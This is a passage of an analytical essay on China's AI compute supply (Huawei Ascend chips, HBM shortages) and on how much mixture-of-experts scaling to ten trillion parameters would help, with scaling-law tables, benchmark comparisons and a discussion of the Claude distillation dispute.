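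In March, Grunewald expected the Huawei chips made in China in 2026 to equal about 80,000 B300s, or some 200,000 H100s. Epoch's estimate is more than four times as high, partly because it includes the 950PRs. By that estimate, mainland China seems to have gained the equivalent of about a million H100s this year, rather than the 370,000 left in Grunewald's forecast after subtracting the missing H200s. Most of the difference consists of chips that are better for serving than for pre-training, or that Huawei made with stockpiled memory it can't easily replace.

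### When the stockpile runs out

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so a 910C needs eight. Huawei can't use the stockpile for its newer 950DT, because the chip's 96-gigabyte version needs four larger, faster stacks.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei would then have to stop making most of its 910Cs, which provide nearly two-fifths of the computing power it is adding in 2026. Huawei also depended on foreign factories for the 910C's processors, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, it relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies, probably because a large die is more likely to contain a defect.

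Future supply of the chips best suited to training therefore depends largely on CXMT, China's biggest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 silicon wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei will get 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM this year and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers buy more.

On these assumptions, Huawei's supply of chips with Chinese HBM would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028. That would be enough for more than a dozen ten-trillion-parameter programmes if Chinese developers used the chips for nothing else. But Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by then. Chinese companies could find it much easier to train the models they are now planning and still have far less total compute than American companies.

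The comparison with Nvidia somewhat understates Huawei, because the 2028 figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips such as the 950PR that don't use HBM. Huawei could keep making chips without HBM for serving users and save its HBM for training. Its published plans through 2029 don't suggest that it will, but a memory shortage could change them.

Even a great deal of smuggling would not close the gap. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch thinks implausible. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

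By 2028, HBM may no longer be the main problem. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM this year as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 2.7 times to nine times. More memory would then help Huawei less, because its chips would be further behind Nvidia's.

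### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei said in a keynote at ISCAS 2026, an engineering conference, that it plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

SMIC can't provide most of this improvement by making transistors smaller. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its next chips, and the process SMIC will probably use for the 970 would fit only about 20 per cent more than SMIC's current best. So Huawei must put more or larger dies in each package, which costs more and makes manufacturing faults more likely. It also plans to stack processors, a method it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it will not arrive until 2030.

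Huawei has responded to Nvidia's lead by arguing that the speed of the whole system matters, not just the speed of each chip. It planned to ship a system with 8,192 of its 950DT chips by the end of 2026, and one with 15,488 of its 960 chips a year later. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips each. Six of the 8,192-chip systems would have almost as many chips as the 50,000-chip cluster in Cunningham's estimate. With 96 gigabytes per chip, each of these systems would have nearly 800 terabytes of memory, about five times what a ten-trillion-parameter model's training state needs.

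Any of the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but in Huawei's 8,192-chip system, data going to a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Developers can limit the congestion by assigning work that requires frequent communication to nearby chips, which is easier for some models than for others. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much speed the system loses when all its chips communicate at once.

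Better software could also get more out of the same chips. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilization without new hardware, and Huawei says it has raised utilization by half and cut daily training failures by 70 per cent. Cunningham points out that Huawei gave no starting figures for either claim. Epoch thinks Huawei's software could improve faster as more Chinese developers use it and report problems. The American rule on rented computing gives them another reason to use it.

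### Other Chinese chipmakers

Several Chinese companies besides Huawei supply AI chips. Cunningham reports that Cambricon shipped about 142,000 in 2025. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year, and Biren has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its chips are in use. Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and Enflame add to the supply.

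A developer can't easily combine all of these chips into one large cluster because they use different software, links and number formats. There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model on chips from several makers at once. But the smaller makers' chips can still run experiments or serve users.

Alibaba is the most important exception to Huawei's dominance, because it says it is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself. If this includes pre-training, and the model is one of the larger ones Eddie Wu announced, Alibaba will have gone well beyond what Meituan did with LongCat. It would also show that a company can train a model that large without waiting for an allocation from Huawei.

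But Alibaba's chips need HBM too, and Epoch expects Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Biren to take a growing share of Chinese HBM. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, and Tencent also has a long-term deal, although both deals may be mostly for ordinary memory. Until Chinese factories make much more HBM, a new chip from Alibaba or Cambricon may partly replace an Ascend that Huawei could have made, so it may add less to China's total computing power than its speed suggests.

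## Whether more parameters make a better model

Larger models are usually better, but how much better depends on what else grows with the parameter count. Tripling the count by adding experts, with little more arithmetic per token, helps much less than enlarging the whole model. A company could therefore get enough chips for a ten-trillion-parameter model and still be disappointed with the result.

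### How loss falls with size and text

During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the loss falls by 0.01, the model gives the correct token about 1 per cent more probability on average. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many small models and then use to predict the loss of a larger one.

For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual formula is

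L = a/N^α + b/D^β + ε

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the developer adds training text. The last term stays the same because text is partly unpredictable.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, extended this formula to MoE models. The team, mostly from Tencent, ran 446 experiments on models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters, using 10 to 50 billion tokens. They changed one feature at a time and recorded the loss. Without the details about the number and type of experts, their formula is

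L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/N_a^α + h × N_a/N + ε

N is now the total number of parameters and N_a the number active for each token. The fitted values are about 0.24 for α and about 0.47 for β. Doubling the total parameters therefore shrinks the first term by about 15 per cent, and doubling the active parameters shrinks the third by the same proportion. Doubling the text shrinks the second term by 28 per cent. The returns diminish because each doubling removes a fraction of what is left and takes twice as many new parameters or tokens as the last one.

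The team also tried a formula with only total parameters and tokens. Its predictions were off by 0.018 on average, three times the error of the full formula. Total size was a fairly rough guide even among models that one team had trained on the same text.

### More experts for the same compute

Moonshot tested the effect of extra experts before it built K2. According to *Kimi K2*, the company varied the total number of experts but kept eight active for each token, plus one that every token uses. The training runs were small, at about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP each. The table shows how much compute different designs needed to reach the same loss.

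| Total experts | Compute needed, relative to 384 experts |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.69 |
| 128 | 1.39 |
| 256 | 1.15 |
| 384 | 1.00 |

Going from 64 to 128 experts saved 18 per cent of the compute. Going from 128 to 256 saved 17 per cent, but took twice as many new experts. Adding another 128, for a total of 384, saved only 13 per cent. Moonshot stopped there because more experts would have made the infrastructure more complicated.

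If this trend continued, enlarging K3 to ten trillion parameters only by adding experts would help about as much as training K3 with 45 per cent more compute. Enlarging the active part in proportion would take 3.6 times the compute. Extra experts can therefore replace some of the missing compute, but not most of it. Even the 45 per cent is doubtful, because the enlarged model would have about 200 experts for each one it used, and Moonshot's experiments stopped at 64.

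A larger study from Amazon, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), found a similar benefit but also a practical limit. It used about 150 training runs with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of FLOP, the predicted loss kept falling as the active share of parameters shrank, down to the lowest share in the data, about 1.5 per cent.

However, the number of useful FLOP a real cluster delivers in a given time depends on the model's design. In a model with many small experts, the chips spend more of their time exchanging tokens. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on 512 of Nvidia's B200s, the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per useful FLOP as the densest. When they fixed the number of chips (128 to 1,024) and days (10 to 40) instead of the number of FLOP, the best active share was between about 4 and 8.5 per cent, and it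 didn't fall steadily as the budget grew.

K3, with 3.7 per cent, is at the sparse end of that range. Moonshot has different software and a different cluster, so its limit may be lower. But a developer with slow links between its chips would have to stop adding experts sooner, which is one way poor hardware can make a model worse even if the training run finishes.

The Amazon team checked its predictions by training four larger models. Two had 8.5 billion active parameters each, but one had 66 billion in total and the other 250 billion. The 250-billion model ran at about 8 per cent lower utilization but was still one of the two leading models in the test.

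Zhao and colleagues recommend a higher active share, but for a different problem. For a model of K2's size, their formula gives the lowest loss at about 20 per cent. The share falls to about 5 per cent if the developer stops raising it once the gains become small, which is still above K2's share of about 3 per cent. They held the total size fixed and asked how much of the model to use for each token, so a higher share takes more arithmetic. Moonshot and Amazon held the arithmetic fixed and asked how many parameters to spread it over, which is closer to the choice facing a company that is short of chips.

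### From small experiments to ten trillion

All of these experiments are much smaller than the planned models. Zhao and colleagues checked their formula on models with at most 9 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. A ten-trillion-parameter model would be about 1,100 times as large, and 35 trillion tokens would be 350 times as much text. The model would also be 40 times as large as Amazon's biggest test model, and training it would take nearly 80,000 times as much compute as Moonshot's experiments.

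The formulas can still give a rough estimate of how much the extra parameters might help. The table shows the predicted change in loss relative to a model of K3's size trained on 35 trillion tokens. It assumes the expert settings that each team usually found best.

| Change | Training compute | Tencent formula | Amazon formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters, same active share | 3.6 times as much | 0.031 lower | 0.054 lower |
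| 10 trillion parameters, same active count | the same | 0.013 lower | about the same |
| Same model, twice the text | twice as much | 0.003 lower | 0.019 lower |
| 10 trillion parameters, same active share, a tenth of the text | about a third as much | 0.007 lower | 0.031 higher |

The two teams used different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable. Each formula's predicted gain is better judged against the gain it gives for the step from K2 to K3. If K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, the formulas give loss reductions of 0.040 and 0.081 for its extra size and text. By either formula, going from K3 to a ten-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters would reduce loss by two-thirds to three-quarters as much. That would be a substantial gain, and it would take 3.6 times as much compute as K3.

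If the developer kept the active count at 104 billion, it would get less than half of that gain according to Tencent's formula and none according to Amazon's. The active share would be about 1 per cent, slightly below the lowest share that Amazon tested, and Amazon's researchers don't claim that their results hold there. I trust the direction of these results more than the exact numbers.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) predicts larger gains from total size. In its formula, the loss is inversely proportional to the total parameter count raised to the power of 0.052, with small corrections for the experts. Going from K3's size to ten trillion parameters would lower the loss by about 6 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent in the Tencent formula and 4.7 per cent in Amazon's. But this formula has no term for the unpredictable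 part of text, so it probably exaggerates the gains at very large sizes.

Loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. A slightly lower loss may matter a great deal in long reasoning, where one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

### Released models that don't fit the pattern

Comparing LongCat-2.0 with DeepSeek V4-Pro is close to a controlled comparison, because the two models have the same number of total parameters, nearly the same number of active parameters and about the same pre-training compute. Yet LongCat-2.0 performs far worse than other models of its size.

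Something other than size or pre-training compute must explain the difference. Meituan may have trained on worse text, done less post-training or chosen a weaker design. Its Chinese chips are a less likely cause, since they do the same arithmetic as Nvidia's. However, getting them to run may have left Meituan less time for everything else.

DeepSeek has also reported that V4-Flash, after more post-training, did better than the preview version of V4-Pro on several agent tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as V4-Pro.

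The comparison favours the smaller model, because it had newer post-training and DeepSeek was reporting on its own products. V4-Pro would probably also have improved with the same post-training. But for this kind of work, the extra post-training apparently helped more than having over five times as many parameters.

Kimi K3 is ahead of both LongCat-2.0 and V4-Pro, as we would expect if size helps. It has 1.75 times as many parameters as either and about twice as many active ones. But it also has a newer architecture, so we can't tell from its lead how much the size contributed.

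Models from the same family allow a cleaner comparison. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across many subjects, includes two MoE models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The one with 397 billion parameters answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly, and the one with 122 billion answered 39 per cent. The larger model scored four percentage points higher with more than three times as many parameters in total and 1.7 times as many active.

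The same test suggests that better training makes size more valuable. Among Qwen models without experts, a tenfold increase in size added about 7.6 points in the Qwen3 generation and 14.8 in Qwen3.5. Alibaba had probably improved its data and methods in between, though differences in post-training may also have contributed to the larger gain. If better data explains part of that gain, a company with poor data would get less from ten trillion parameters than one with good data.

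Size also matters more for some abilities than others. DeepSeek trained several small Qwen models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
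| 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself (37 billion active) | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The Qwen models' MATH scores hardly changed between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while their GPQA scores rose by 13 points. Someone who looked only at MATH might have concluded that a larger model was a waste of chips. Even the largest of these models has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the planned ones, but the same problem could arise if people judged a ten-trillion-parameter model by tests on which smaller models already score near the maximum.

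More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch thinks xAI probably used compute inefficiently on Grok 3 and Grok 4, and guesses that ByteDance did the same with Doubao Pro. ByteDance may therefore need to catch up in how it trains models as well as in how large it makes them.

### Guesses about American models

People often justify the Chinese plans by pointing to the size of Anthropic's models, but estimates of that size differ. Some industry estimates put Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 at 5 trillion, while others put Anthropic's largest model close to 10 trillion.

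Outsiders can guess a model's size from how fast it produces text. Epoch uses this kind of reasoning to suggest that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the full versions. But speed depends mainly on the active parameters, the number format and how many chips share the work, so a company can make a huge model fast by activating only a small part of it. Price is no better a guide, because companies charge what customers will pay.

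If Fable 5 has 5 trillion parameters, K3 came close to it on some tests with little more than half as many. If Fable 5 is smaller, Anthropic's lead depends less on total size than Chinese developers may believe. We can't use these estimates to show that size produces capability, especially if the people making them assumed that such capable models must be large.

### The gap with American models

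K3 looked very close to the American models when it came out in July. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It also led all models on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated work in business software, with 53 per cent.

By November the gap on the index was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. That was six times the gap four months earlier, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A harder set of tests can separate models that looked nearly equal on an easier one. Anthropic had also released a newer model. The November gap is still large, but the index doesn't measure what each model costs to run or how well it does on work unlike the tests.

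The gap between two other K3 results is even wider. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 leads a ranking for building web pages with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631. The ranking is based on people's votes for the better of two results, and on the usual scale for such votes, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 per cent of the time. But K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 per cent.

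Each result measures only part of a model's ability. Voters can judge a web page's appearance more easily than the reliability of its code. Success on the mathematics problems is hard to fake, but few users need help with research mathematics. Ryan Fedasiuk's claim that K3 had cut the American lead to weeks is believable for web pages but hard to accept for mathematics.

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones in time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to the start of 2026, Chinese models reached each score on the index about seven months after American ones on average. In April, Epoch reported that this lag had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat.

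The average leaves out K3 and all later models. It also counts models from their release date, so it understates the American lead if American companies hold their best models back for longer. Labs can also train specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch warns that models trained on another model's outputs may be especially likely to do better on tests than in general use.

### Running out of good text

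A larger model can't make up for every shortage of data. In both the Tencent and Amazon formulas, the term for text is separate and doesn't shrink when the developer adds parameters. With a tenth of the text, a ten-trillion-parameter model would be slightly better than K3 by one formula and clearly worse by the other, as the last row of the table of predicted losses shows.

That example may be relevant to ByteDance, because Zhang Yiming complained that its data sets were small. He may have been talking only about high-quality text, and ByteDance may have found more since then.

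More chips would help with a shortage of text only indirectly, by letting a developer rewrite the good text it already has with a model. *Kimi K2* describes a test in which Moonshot gave an early version of K2 the same factual material in three forms and then asked it short factual questions.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated 10 times | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version, repeated 10 times | 27.4% |
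| Ten rewritten versions, each used once | 28.9% |

Rewriting clearly worked better than repetition, but the gain from making ten versions instead of one was small. Moonshot rewrote each of its large text collections at most twice. It warned that rewriting could introduce factual errors and might not work equally well for every kind of source.

Rewriting text with a model takes relatively little compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model like K2 could generate 10 trillion tokens with less than 1 per cent of the arithmetic in the ten-trillion-parameter run. Even if the chips ran much less efficiently during generation, the total would probably be a few per cent. Finding enough good text to rewrite and checking the results are harder.

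### A larger model makes post-training dearer

According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot made K3 so large because it thought developers of open models had neglected bigger pre-trained models. Moonshot argues that these developers had made fast progress with reinforcement learning and with giving models more time to work, but had mostly stayed near one trillion parameters.

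DeepSeek's experience with V4-Flash seems to support the opposite choice. The two cases are consistent if each company improved what it had neglected. An open-model developer that had spent two years on post-training might gain more from a larger model, while one with a new and barely post-trained model might gain more from reinforcement learning.

A company with limited compute can do less reinforcement learning on a larger model. If a ten-trillion-parameter model activated the same share of its parameters as K3, each token it produced during reinforcement learning would take 3.6 times as much arithmetic. With the same chips and time, the developer could run only 28 per cent as many attempts of the same length at a task.

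The trade would be worthwhile if the larger model learned more from each attempt or succeeded more often. Otherwise, the developer could end up with a better pre-trained model but a worse finished product. American companies are less likely to face this choice because they have more compute for both stages.

### The distillation dispute

American companies give distillation as another explanation for the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and several other Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models.

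The nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic linked to suspected distillation would be enough data to make a difference. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. If the exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would contain nearly 200 billion tokens, though these would be divided among several companies. However, the count is Anthropic's own, Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts.

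Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, but this does not rule out that it trained on Claude's outputs. The accusation and the denial could both be true, because Moonshot could have used those outputs in post-training while most of K3's improvement came from better pre-training.

The test results don't show how much of K3's performance comes from copying. K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages, which is hard to explain by copying alone. We might expect a model to be weak in advanced mathematics, as K3 is, if it had copied finished answers without doing enough reinforcement learning of its own. But Moonshot may instead have put more effort into code.

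Larger models may also gain more from distillation. In DeepSeek's experiments with R1, the larger Qwen models learned more from the same teacher. A ten-trillion-parameter model might therefore learn more from Claude's answers than K3 could, if its developer could still get them. Epoch points out that American companies could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

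A company that loses access to another model's answers can have its own model generate answers instead, but the chip time this takes depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose Moonshot wanted 100 billion tokens of correct solutions from K3. If one attempt in ten succeeded, K3 would have to generate a trillion tokens. At 5 per cent utilization, that would take about 6 per cent as much chip time as K3's pre-training on 35 trillion tokens at 30 per cent utilization. On harder problems, where one attempt in a hundred succeeded, it would take more than half as much chip time as the pre-training.
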